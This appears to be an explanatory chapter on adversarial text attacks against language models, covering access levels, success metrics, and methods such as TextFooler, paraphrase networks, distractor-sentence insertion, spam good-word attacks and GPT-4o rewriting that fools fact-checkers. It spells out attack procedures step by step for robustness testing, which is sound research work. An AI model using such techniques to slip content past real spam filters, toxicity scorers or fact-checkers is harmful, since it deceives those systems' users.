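# Generating adversarial text with and without access to a language model's gradients

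## What an adversarial text is and what the tester can see of the model

An adversarial text is an input edited so that a language model gets it wrong, although its correct label has not changed. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from sentiment analysis, the task of sorting reviews into positive and negative. A classifier built on Google's language model BERT rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the rating to negative with 100% confidence, although a human reader would call both sentences praise.

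Such inputs are older than language models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes them as evasion attacks and traces the earliest to 1988, followed by demonstrations against spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradients, explained below, were an effective way to produce them, and much of the work on text adapts later work on image recognition. Attackers want these inputs, and so do people responsible for a model, because they show how much its answers depend on wording that shouldn't matter.

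### The definition

Write F(x) for the label that the model gives a text x, and y for the correct label. An edited text x′ is adversarial when four things hold:

- F(x) = y, so the model was right to begin with;
- F(x′) ≠ F(x), so the edit changed its answer;
- x′ meets every constraint that the tester has set;
- the correct label of x′ is still y.

*OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) defines the task in nearly these words. The constraints come from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which treats each constraint as a yes-or-no test on the pair of texts.

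The last condition is the most difficult because no program can check it with certainty. Research on images could largely avoid this problem. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) gives the usual formula for images: find the x′ closest to x that the model labels differently. If the change is too small to see, the correct label is almost certainly the same. In text, however, any change of wording is visible, and one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore use approximate checks, such as a cap on the number of changed words, a grammar checker, or a minimum similarity between numerical summaries of the two texts.

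Even a perfect test of whether an edit preserves meaning would not always show whether the correct label has stayed the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Only human readers can settle whether the label still applies, and researchers who have asked them have often found that the meaning had changed too.

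The correct label for the sentence "The plot was dull and the acting poor" is negative. If a classifier labels "The plot was tedious and the acting poor" positive, that sentence is an adversarial text, but the classifier is right to label "The plot was gripping and the acting superb" positive. A script that checks only whether the label changed would count both as successes. Readers would probably disagree about the correct label for "The plot was quiet and the acting modest".

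### Why a gradient does not lead to a word

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. The smaller version of BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, with 768 numbers for each. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on those numbers.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 95% for the sentence about the dull plot, the loss is about 0.05. If it gives "negative" 40%, the loss is about 0.92. Someone looking for an adversarial text tries to increase the loss.

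The gradient tells them which way to push. It lists, for every number in the input, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. For a small change δ to the embeddings e,

loss(e + δ) ≈ loss(e) + gradient · δ,

and one backward pass through the model, a computation that runs from the loss back to the input, yields the whole list.

For an image, the gradient is nearly all one needs to make an adversarial example. A pixel is a brightness value, so it remains valid when made slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method, a standard technique for images, adjusts the pixels in a single small step using the gradient, and the resulting picture looks like the original.

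The same step on a sentence produces an embedding that matches no word. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, with "dull" at (2.0, 1.0) and "tedious" at (2.6, 1.4), and that the gradient at "dull" pointed along (0.6, −0.8). A step of length 0.1 leads to (2.06, 0.92), which is not the embedding of any word. Belinkov and Glass describe the natural fix, which is to take the word with the closest embedding, but after so short a step that word is still "dull". A longer step does reach other words, but it may go beyond the region where the approximation is reliable.

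Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that scoring word replacements by gradient assumes that the loss is close to linear around the text and that the other features stay fixed while one changes. They think neither assumption holds in most cases, but report that the search usually finds an adversarial text anyway, so the gradient still works as a hint about which edits to try.

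### Four levels of access

Only someone who has a model's parameters can compute its gradients. Zeng and colleagues sort methods by what each one requires from the target model, which is the model being tested. The table follows their scheme, but its scores are invented.

| Access | What the tester gets back for "The plot was dull and the acting poor" | Other names in papers | Methods that need it |
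|---|---|---|---|
| No queries | Nothing | Blind; hard black-box | SCPN (paraphrase), VIPER (look-alike characters) |
| Labels only | Negative | Decision-based; hard-label | SEA (paraphrase rules) |
| Scores | Negative 0.93, positive 0.07 | Score-based; soft-label | TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack (word substitution) |
| Full gradients | The scores, and the slope of the loss for every number in every embedding | White-box | HotFlip (character or word substitution) |

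Each level includes the ones above it, so a tester with gradients can always run a method that needs only labels.

Na, Choi and Lee (2025) argue in *Q-FAKER* that an outsider normally cannot query the model at all. Most models sit inside a larger system, so an outsider may see what the system does, such as whether a message arrives, but never the model's own output. A long run of near-identical inputs also looks suspicious. Testers can be in this position too, for instance when they write one fixed test set for several vendors' models. In *Learning to Attack*, Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) judged the success rates of most methods that don't query the model unsatisfactory, and pointed out that those that rewrite whole sentences cannot guarantee that the text keeps its original label.

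Many commercial services offer label-only access. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *LBA* that most real-world interfaces return no confidence scores. Zang and colleagues used MeaningCloud's sentiment service as their label-only target. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) study a harder case in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*. They attack fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence for a claim, compare the two and return only true or false. They allow themselves ten queries per claim. When a rewrite fools such a system, the tester cannot tell whether the retrieval or the comparison went wrong.

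Zang and colleagues chose Microsoft's Azure Text Analytics for score access. The best-known case of score access is probably Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. The service stays active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rerun earlier robustness tests against it.

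A model's developer can compute its full gradients, and so can anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model. NIST calls it a very strong assumption that an attacker has this access, but says the main reason to test with it is to see how a system performs against a worst-case adversary.

NIST uses the term grey-box access for cases between these extremes, where the tester knows something useful about the model, such as its architecture or the kind of data it learned from. Testers commonly use this knowledge to train a surrogate model, then use the surrogate's gradients to find edits that they hope will also fool the target. Researchers call it transfer when the edited texts fool both models. Na and colleagues use a surrogate's gradients without querying the target, so it helps to check which model's gradients a published method uses.

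Papers use "black-box" and "model-agnostic" in different senses. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses "black-box" for query-only access, while Zeng and colleagues also count blind methods as black-box. Morris and colleagues call the TextAttack software model-agnostic because it can test a model written in any framework, provided that the model takes text and returns a usable output. Na and colleagues want methods to be model-agnostic because the target is often unknown, and their own method never queries it. A reader who takes "model-agnostic" in the second sense when the first is meant may assume that a method needs no access to the target when it needs hundreds of queries. It is safer to call a method model-agnostic if it uses neither the target's parameters nor its gradients, even if it queries the target heavily, and to keep "query-free" for methods that never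 query the target.

### The four parts of a method

Morris and colleagues built TextAttack on the observation that published methods share most of their machinery. They break each one into four parts:

- a goal, which decides whether the model's output counts as a success (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label);
- the permitted edits, such as swapping a word for a near neighbour in embedding space;
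- the constraints, which throw out unacceptable results;
- a search, which decides which edits to try and in what order.

In their scheme, the goal of TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution method, is to make the model give any wrong label. The permitted edit replaces a word with one of its neighbours in a set of embeddings that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Under the constraints, the two words must be a small distance apart and have the same part of speech, the original and edited sentences must have similar vectors, and function words such as "the" cannot be replaced. The search ranks the words by their influence on the model's answer and tries replacing them one by one, starting with the most influential.

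A higher published success rate can come from looser constraints rather than a better search. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than an older method based on a genetic algorithm, but TextFooler accepted word pairs with a similarity of 0.5, while the older method required 0.75. When Morris and colleagues held the constraints equal, the genetic search had the higher success rate.

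Search is necessary at all because of a simple count. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, give it for word substitution. If a text has N words and each has M possible substitutes, every word has M + 1 options (itself included), which makes (M + 1)^N − 1 edited texts. "The plot was dull and the acting poor" has eight words. With ten substitutes for each, the number of variants is

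11^8 − 1 = 214,358,880.

At a thousand model runs per second, trying them all would take about two and a half days for one short sentence and about 21 billion years for a sentence of twenty words.

Constraints reduce the number of variants. If the function words must stay, only "plot", "dull", "acting" and "poor" can change, which leaves 11^4 − 1 = 14,640 variants. Testing them all would take about fifteen seconds on the tester's own hardware but is impossible with ten queries. Every method therefore avoids testing most of the variants. A plain greedy search might use eight queries to rank the words and at most eighty more to try ten substitutes for each, for a total of at most 88. It needs so few because it fixes each choice before moving to the next word. Guo and colleagues object to this because an early choice can rule out a combination of edits that works only together.

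### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Two figures dominate the results. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct texts for which the method finds an edit that changes the model's answer. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still gets right once every successful edit is in place. They are linked:

accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

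If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and a method makes it misclassify 720 of those 900, the method's success rate is 80% and the model's accuracy under attack is 18%.

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank models in opposite orders. In the TextAttack paper, a small sentiment model scored 77.30% on unedited text and 64.57% under HotFlip, which works out to a success rate of 16.5%. A second copy, trained on TextFooler's adversarial texts, scored 61.85% on unedited text and 55.75% under HotFlip, a success rate of 9.9%. The second copy is more robust by success rate but almost nine points worse by accuracy under attack, because the training had lowered its accuracy on unedited text so much. Published figures for either measure should therefore include the model's accuracy on unedited text.

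Neither figure measures robustness directly. A search that stops too early misses adversarial texts, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Counting edits that change the correct label as successes makes it look less robust. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### What a tester trades away

Choosing a method means trading off access, cost, fluency (whether the text reads as natural and grammatical) and label preservation. Cost depends mostly on the query budget, the number of times the tester may run the target on one original text. Guo and colleagues note that queries cost money and, for an attacker, raise the risk of exposure. For fluency, papers often report perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity usually means more ordinary text.

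Zeng and colleagues tested fifteen methods against BERT on short film-review sentences. TextFooler, which uses the model's scores, succeeded on 90% of texts with about 130 queries each. The paraphrase generator SCPN, which doesn't need scores, succeeded on 68% with 11 queries each. SCPN's texts were also more fluent as measured by perplexity, 432 against 621. But their measured similarity in meaning to the originals was 0.56, against 0.87 for TextFooler, so many of SCPN's successes may be sentences whose correct label had changed.

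Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. Zang and colleagues reported an average of more than 2,000 queries per text for particle swarm search, in which many candidate texts move towards the best found so far. Zeng and colleagues measured 178 for the same method on their short sentences. The query limit can also determine whether an attack succeeds. When Na and colleagues capped every method at ten queries, TextFooler's success rate was 0.2% or less on all eight of their datasets. The datasets differ from those in the OpenAttack test, so the cap may not explain the whole fall from 90%, but a method that uses its first queries to rank words has few left for changing them.

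## Paraphrasing a text or adding words to it

Methods that swap single words use many of their queries to find out which words matter. A tester can skip that step by rewriting the whole sentence or by adding text next to it. Both approaches can work with very little knowledge of the target model. For example, the review "The plot was dull and the acting poor" stays negative if a tester paraphrases it as "Besides its dull plot, the film had poor acting" or extends it to "The plot was dull and the acting poor. I saw it on a Tuesday".

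### Paraphrasing to a chosen sentence structure

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) decided against using paraphrasing software, which was still unreliable, on the grounds that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced the syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), a paraphraser that lets its user choose the grammatical structure of the result.

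Iyyer and colleagues trained their paraphrasing network on more than 50 million pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording. Each pair contained an English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart into English. They used a parser to get the grammatical structure, or parse, of both sentences. The network learned to produce the second sentence from the first sentence and the second one's parse.

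Paraphrasing a new sentence takes four steps:

1. The user supplies the sentence and a template, which is the top two levels of a parse. The template of "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. For "Besides its dull plot, the film had poor acting" it is a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.
2. A separate network expands the template into a full parse, using the parse of the original sentence as a guide. Without this step the paraphraser often lost the meaning and wrote short, formulaic sentences.
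3. The paraphraser writes the new sentence word by word, drawing on the original sentence and on the relevant part of the new parse.
4. A filter discards any result that shares too few word sequences with the original, or whose embedding is too far from the original's.

Some templates don't suit some sentences. When Iyyer and colleagues applied a question template to "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes," they got "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" Crowdworkers who rated 100 filtered paraphrases judged 62% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19% to be ungrammatical paraphrases, and 18% not to be paraphrases.

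None of these steps involves the target model, which Iyyer and colleagues used only at the end. They tried ten templates on each sentence and counted an example as broken if the model classified the original correctly but at least one paraphrase incorrectly. Their targets were two small recurrent networks, one that classified the sentiment of film reviews and one that judged entailment, meaning how one sentence bears on the truth of another. SCPN broke 41.8% of the sentiment examples and 33.8% of the entailment examples. Plain back-translation, in which they translated each sentence into Czech and back and kept the ten most probable results, broke 20.2% of the sentiment examples and 20.4% of the entailment examples.

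The 41.8% needs two adjustments to be read as a robustness figure. It is a share of all held-out examples, including those the model already got wrong. Since the model was right on about 83% of its test set, the attack success rate would be closer to 50%. On the other hand, crowdworkers gave the original label to only 77% of the successful sentiment paraphrases they checked. In one success, the original review called a film moody and heartbreaking, and the paraphrase left out both words. If that 77% holds for all the successful paraphrases, SCPN produced valid adversarial paraphrases for about 32% of the sentiment examples. The same correction lowers the figure for back-translation from 20% to about 14%.

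The figure also depends on having ten tries. A tester who cannot query the target has to submit one paraphrase without knowing which of the ten would work, and will succeed less often.

### From single paraphrases to rules

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for search-and-replace rules that cause the same mistake in many texts, because a developer can't tell what to repair from a long list of sentences that fool the model. Their method needs only the labels that the target model outputs.

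It starts from back-translation through Portuguese and French. The translation models give each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x a probability P(x′|x), but these probabilities are not comparable between sentences. If a sentence has twenty good paraphrases, they share the probability among them and each one gets little. Ribeiro and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

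S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

They asked crowdworkers which paraphrases meant the same as the original and set the cutoff for S at 0.0008 to fit the answers. A paraphrase can therefore be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still count as equivalent. The method queries the target with one paraphrase at a time until the label changes or S falls below the cutoff.

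Suppose a model answers "Which color is it?" differently from "What color is it?" The method proposes several rules that would make this change, from narrow ones (replace "What color" with "Which color") to general ones (replace "What" with "Which" before any noun). It drops rules that damage too many sentences. Replacing every "What" with "Which", for instance, would produce "Which is he doing?" The method then builds a short list from the remaining rules, adding at each step the rule that causes the most new mistakes, weighted by how similar the changed sentences are to the originals. A person then accepts or rejects each rule.

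Some of the resulting rules are trivial. Doubling the question mark made a reading comprehension model wrong on 3% of the questions it had answered correctly. Replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" changed 4%. Changing "color" to "colour" made a model that answers questions about pictures get 2.2% of its previously correct answers wrong.

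Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write such rules by hand. The experts' rules changed 3.3% of the sentiment classifier's correct predictions, while the generated rules that the same experts accepted changed 10.9%. For the model that answers questions about pictures, the figures were 3.0% and 14.2%. The experts accepted about 17 of 20 generated rules for sentiment but fewer than 9 of 20 for pictures, where replacing "on" with "in" can change a question's meaning, so the human check matters more for that task.

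People also found valid rewordings more often by choosing from the method's suggestions than by writing their own. Crowdworkers who had ten attempts to fool the sentiment classifier wrote a valid rewording of their own in 25% of comparisons. The method's top suggestion was valid in 26%, and the share rose to 33% when people picked from its top five.

Developers can easily act on rules by applying them to the training data and retraining the model. After Ribeiro and colleagues did this with the sentiment classifier, its error rate on texts altered by the rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4%, with no significant change in its ordinary accuracy. However, the method is limited because translation models mostly keep the structure of a sentence. Those of 2018 were also inaccurate on long texts, so Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method only to single sentences.

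### Back-translation and word swaps in Bangla

Back-translation needs only a pair of translation models, so it is attractive for languages that lack the synonym lists many word-swapping methods rely on. Bangla has more than 230 million speakers and few such resources. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on five Bangla sentiment models and four datasets. A paraphrasing model succeeded on 15.3% of texts, back-translation through English on 21.5%, and TextFooler on 32.1%. BAE, which hides a word and has a language model fill the gap, succeeded on 54.2%.

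Word swaps did clearly better in these figures, but Ahmed and colleagues had already trained all the models on adversarial texts, so the rates don't describe ordinary models. Their paraphrase and back-translation methods also produce one new text per original and test it once, whereas TextFooler and BAE can keep trying words until one works, so some of the gap probably comes from the number of tries. Ahmed and colleagues expect that sampling several paraphrases and keeping the best would raise the rate.

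No human readers checked the labels either. Ahmed and colleagues used an automatic similarity score instead, and they warn that it can be too high for very short Bangla texts. They show one successful paraphrase that changed the meaning of the original. The problem could be worse for BAE. If it hides "dull" in "The plot was dull", the word "good" fits the gap but reverses the meaning.

A third word-swapping method, developed by Ahmed and colleagues, succeeded on 26% to 31% of texts in a trial on a single model without adversarial training, but on only 0.2% in the main comparison. They attribute the drop to adversarial training. But the rate was just as low against models trained only on paraphrases, and BAE still succeeded on 56.2% of texts against those models, so there may be another cause.

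The ranking of the models is more useful to a tester than the ranking of the methods. MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, was the hardest to fool with paraphrase (9.2%), back-translation, TextFooler and BAE (40.2%). BanglishBERT was the easiest to fool with all four. In this case, a test with only one paraphrase per text would have identified the same best and worst models as the much more aggressive search.

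### Rewriting with a large language model

A general-purpose language model can paraphrase without special training and follow instructions about what to try next. Bethany and colleagues used both abilities to attack fact-checking systems. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrites a claim. The rewrite must score high enough on two similarity measures, GPT-4o checks that the central assertion is the same, and a smaller model checks grammar and readability. If the rewrite fails a check or the fact-checker still gives the right verdict, a second copy of GPT-4o reads the record of earlier attempts and revises the first copy's instructions. The attack makes at most ten attempts.

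They ran it on 500 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and published the results in April 2026. The table shows the success rates in percent. Its last column gives the best of four methods that change words or characters.

| Fact-checking system | Rewriting with revised instructions | Rewriting with fixed instructions | Best word or character method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 40.3 | 35.9 | 2.2 |
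| ICL | 30.4 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| Sonar, from the company Perplexity | 20.0 | 14.6 | 1.2 |
| ClaimBuster (older system) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 26.6 |

The last column is not a fair comparison. The word and character methods need scores, which the fact-checkers don't return, so Bethany and colleagues ran them against a surrogate and passed the results on to the real systems. For these methods, the column therefore measures transfer. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry but argue that rewriting itself explains most of the gap, because it does well even with fixed instructions. But the fixed-instruction version also queried the fact-checkers directly, so its results don't separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of access. They do show that revising the instructions adds between 4 and 10 percentage points on the three newer systems.

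ClaimBuster's 97% also needs some care, because Bethany and colleagues counted it as an error when the system reported that it had too little information. ClaimBuster looks for matching words in a store of checked claims, so it often gives that response when the wording changes. A user would then see no verdict, which is a failure, but a different one from being told that a false claim is true.

It is less clear how many of the successful rewrites kept their correct label. They tended to be longer than the originals and used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often, which can change whether a claim is true. For example, "The governor reportedly cut the school budget" is true if a newspaper reported the cut, even if the governor never made it. Human annotators helped set the similarity thresholds on 200 other pairs, but nobody checked the successful rewrites by hand,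 and the model that wrote them also judged whether they kept the original assertion.

Bethany and colleagues also tried a defence in which GPT-4o simplifies each claim before it reaches the fact-checker. This cut the attack's success rate against ICL from 30.4% to 10.6%. They interpret this as a sign that complicated language had led the system to make errors. But they had told GPT-4o to remove ambiguous qualifiers, so it may have partly restored the original claims.

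The successful rewrites were more fluent than the originals as measured by perplexity, which averaged between 73 and 111 for the rewrites, depending on the system, and 207 for the originals. A filter that rejects texts with high perplexity would stop more of the originals than the rewrites. The method cost 30 to 50 cents per claim, and most successes came within four attempts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably write better paraphrases, though a current fact-checker might also be harder to fool.

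### Words added to spam

Insertion has a longer history than automatic paraphrase, because spammers were doing it by the early 2000s. Many filters of the time were naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each word as a separate piece of evidence. In simplified form, a word w adds

log [P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate)]

to the score of a message, and the filter blocks the message if the total is above zero. Take a message that scores 6. If a spammer adds thirteen words that are common in the recipient's legitimate mail and contribute −0.5 each, the total falls to −0.5 and the message gets through. Words picked at random from a dictionary contribute about zero, or even count as signs of spam, so they don't help.

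The right words are hard to find. The programmer Paul Graham argued in 2002 that spammers couldn't find them, because the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the terms they use at work, which differ for everyone. Graham-Cumming tested this on the filter POPFile in 2004 (*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, 2006). When he added random words to a spam message, 0.04% of the messages got through. He then put a remote image in each message so he could detect when one had reached the recipient, and trained a second filter on the words that had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

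Language model researchers would now call this a label-only attack with a query budget of 10,000. Graham-Cumming considered it impractical, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images defeats it by cutting off the attacker's feedback.

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) named the technique and distinguished passive attacks, which get no feedback from the filter, from active ones, which do. According to Graham-Cumming's summary, adding random words or common English words failed against the paper's naive Bayes filter. Adding words more typical of legitimate mail than of spam worked without any feedback, and the active attacks worked very well. Regular retraining protected the filter against all of these attacks. *Adversarial Learning*, also by Lowd and Meek, dropped the assumption in earlier research that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. It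 gave efficient procedures for learning enough about a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as these filters do, to construct an attack on it.

### Distractor sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang extended insertion to neural networks. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. At the end of the paragraph, they added a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Models are usually scored on SQuAD by F1, which gives partial credit for words that the model's answer shares with the correct one.

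A paraphrase tests whether a model is oversensitive, changing its answer when only the wording has changed. Jia and Liang tested for the opposite problem, which they call overstability, where a model treats two sentences as equivalent although a small difference has changed the meaning.

Their main method, AddSent, builds the sentence in four steps. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

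1. Change the question so that its answer no longer matters. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with near neighbours in an embedding space. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
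4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar independently, and three more reject any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent then runs the target model on each approved version (at most five) and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so it needs only the model's answers. A variant called AddOneSent picks an approved version at random and needs no queries.

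AddAny adds text that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions one at a time, trying 20 other common words and every word of the question in each. It keeps whichever word most lowers the expected F1 score, which is calculated from the model's probabilities, so it needs those probabilities as well as the answer. For a ten-word question, one pass over the ten positions takes about 300 queries. If three passes fail, the search adds four new random sequences and makes three more passes on all five, for a maximum of about 5,400 queries. AddCommon works the same way but cannot use words from the question.

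The table gives the average F1 score of the four models on which Jia and Liang tried every method.

| Method | What it needs from the target | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No insertion | – | 75.7 |
| AddCommon | Probabilities, up to thousands of queries | 46.1 |
| AddOneSent | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | Answers, up to five queries | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Probabilities, up to thousands of queries | 6.7 |

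Attacks with more access to a model generally do more damage, but AddOneSent, which makes no queries, did slightly more than AddCommon. AddOneSent relies on the observation that these models search for passages that share words with the question. A good guess about a model's weakness can be more useful than thousands of queries. AddAny combined queries with this observation and reduced the models' performance to almost nothing.

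On a wider set of sixteen models, AddSent lowered the average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4, and none was robust to it. In 96.6% of the new mistakes by the four main models, the answer was a phrase from the added sentence. All these systems date from 2017 or earlier, so the scores are not estimates for current language models.

People did much better. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with AddOneSent and to 79.5 with AddSent. The larger drop comes mostly from the scoring, because AddSent keeps the worst of up to five results, and people asked the same thing five times will sometimes make a mistake. Only 27.3% of the new human mistakes came from the added sentence. Reporting the worst of several tries inflates the error rate for models as well as people.

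AddAny's strings also worked much better on the model they were made for than on others. Strings that reduced one model to an F1 of 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61. AddSent's sentences for the same model left the other three between 33 and 40, close to those models' scores on sentences chosen for them. AddAny's strings are gibberish, and so are the universal triggers, single strings that work on many texts, that researchers later found with gradients.

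Jia and Liang then retrained one of the models on sentences from the first three steps of AddSent. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. A tester who retrains a model on one kind of insertion should therefore test it on another.

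### When an insertion keeps the label

AddSent avoids most of the doubts about labels that paraphrasing raises. The paragraph still contains the sentence that answers the question, so the answer stays correct unless the new sentence contradicts it. Step 1 is meant to prevent such contradictions, and Jia and Liang found only one among 100 successes they checked by hand. In that case, the program replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which left the question's meaning intact, so the added sentence contradicted the correct answer. They added the sentence at the end of the paragraph because one in the middle could separate a word like "he" from the person it refers to.

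Similarly, a spam advertisement followed by the names of the recipient's colleagues is still an advertisement. In general, if a label depends on whether a text contains something, adding other material to a text that already contains it cannot change the label. Adding an advertisement to a friendly letter, however, may well turn the letter into spam, because the letter didn't contain one before.

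Adding a sentence to a review can change its correct label, because the label depends on the balance of everything in the review. "I saw it on a Tuesday" leaves a negative review of a dull film negative because it expresses no opinion, but "I loved every minute and have already booked to see it again" could make the review positive. A method that searches without restrictions for sentences that turn a negative rating positive will tend to find praise, because praise should change the rating.

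### Inserting modifiers

*AdvExpander* (2020) describes a way to insert phrases into a sentence. A parser and a set of handwritten rules find the parts that can take a modifier, such as a prepositional phrase or a relative clause. "The plot" could become "The plot of the second half" or "The plot, which my brother had explained to me,". A generator trained on a large collection of ordinary sentences proposes the modifiers, and the method uses the target's scores to steer the generator towards modifiers that lower the probability of the correct label. If several versions fool the target in the same round, the method returns the one with the lowest perplexity. It can query the target up to 240 times for a pair of sentences and 400 times for a film review.

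Adding words to only one sentence of a pair can change how the two are related. For example, "A man is playing an instrument" follows from "A man is playing a guitar", but "A man in a red coat is playing an instrument" does not. The method therefore adds the same modifier to both sentences in pairs like this.

It places no such restriction on pairs that don't match, so their labels can change. For example, "A man is outdoors" doesn't follow from "A man is playing a guitar", but it does follow from "A man in the park is playing a guitar".

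BERT's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 27.2% on entailment, from 91.3% to 44.2% on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and from 92.0% to 16.4% on film reviews. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, since BERT was still right on 87.9% of unedited reviews that were longer than the average successful edit. Crowdworkers labelled 80.0% of the edited question pairs correctly, compared with 85.0% of the originals and 71.5% of TextFooler's versions. For reviews, they labelled 84.5% of the edited versions correctly, compared with 88.0% of the originals. The human evaluation didn't cover entailment, where an edit could most easily change the label of a pair that doesn't match, so the 27.2% is the least certain of the three accuracies.

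TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy more than the inserted modifiers did on all three tasks, but the two methods often succeeded on different texts. On question pairs, BERT's accuracy was 38.1% under TextFooler alone and 23.8% under the two together. Training on one method's texts gave almost no protection from the other. When another entailment model was trained on 80,000 of TextFooler's texts, its accuracy under inserted modifiers rose only from 23.8% to 24.1%.

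## Substituting words with the help of the model's scores

A tester who sees only labels learns little from an edit that almost works. Scores reveal such near misses. If replacing "dull" with "tedious" takes the probability of "negative" from 93% to 78%, the label stays the same, but the tester knows that the edit helped and can build on it. Most word-substitution methods work this way. The usual point of comparison is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*

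### How TextFooler works

TextFooler starts by finding out which words the model relies on. It runs the model on the original text, then deletes each word in turn and runs the model again. If F_y(x) is the score the model gives the correct label y, the importance of a word w is

importance(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w).

If a deletion changes the label by itself, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word up the ranking. With invented scores, "The plot was dull and the acting poor" might give these results:

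| Deleted word | Score for "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | – |
| dull | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| poor | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| acting | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Any function word | 0.92 | 0.01 |

TextFooler drops the function words from the list and takes the others in order of importance. For each one it does the following:

1. It fetches up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted for synonymy, and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.
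2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards it if the sentence's own vector, which a separate network computes, changes too much.
4. It runs the target on each surviving version. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the version that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

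In the example, replacing "dull" with "drab" might lower the score to 0.74, then replacing "poor" with "weak" might lower it to 0.58, and finally replacing "acting" with "performance" might lower it to 0.45. The model would now label "The plot was drab and the performance weak" positive.

For step 3, Jin and colleagues describe comparing each new version with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the current, already edited version. With the pseudocode's comparison, a series of small changes could pass the filter even though the total change is large. Testers should check which comparison their software makes.

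### Counting the queries

The first three steps run on the tester's own machine, so only candidates that survive the filters cost a query. If the text has W words and TextFooler tries T candidates for each of C words, it needs at most

1 + W + C × T

queries. With ten candidates for each of three words, the example needs at most 1 + 8 + 3 × 10 = 39. A 200-word review in which TextFooler tries 50 candidates for each of 20 words needs at most 1 + 200 + 20 × 50 = 1,201. TextFooler also wastes some queries, because it removes function words only after it has ranked them. Four of the eight deletions in the example are of words that it will never replace.

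TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries per review. On longer reviews from IMDB, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with an average of 1,134 queries. Those reviews averaged 215 words, of which TextFooler changed about 13. The formula gives at most 866 queries for 13 words, so the average probably includes queries spent on the many words for which no candidate helped, and on failed searches that went through the whole text.

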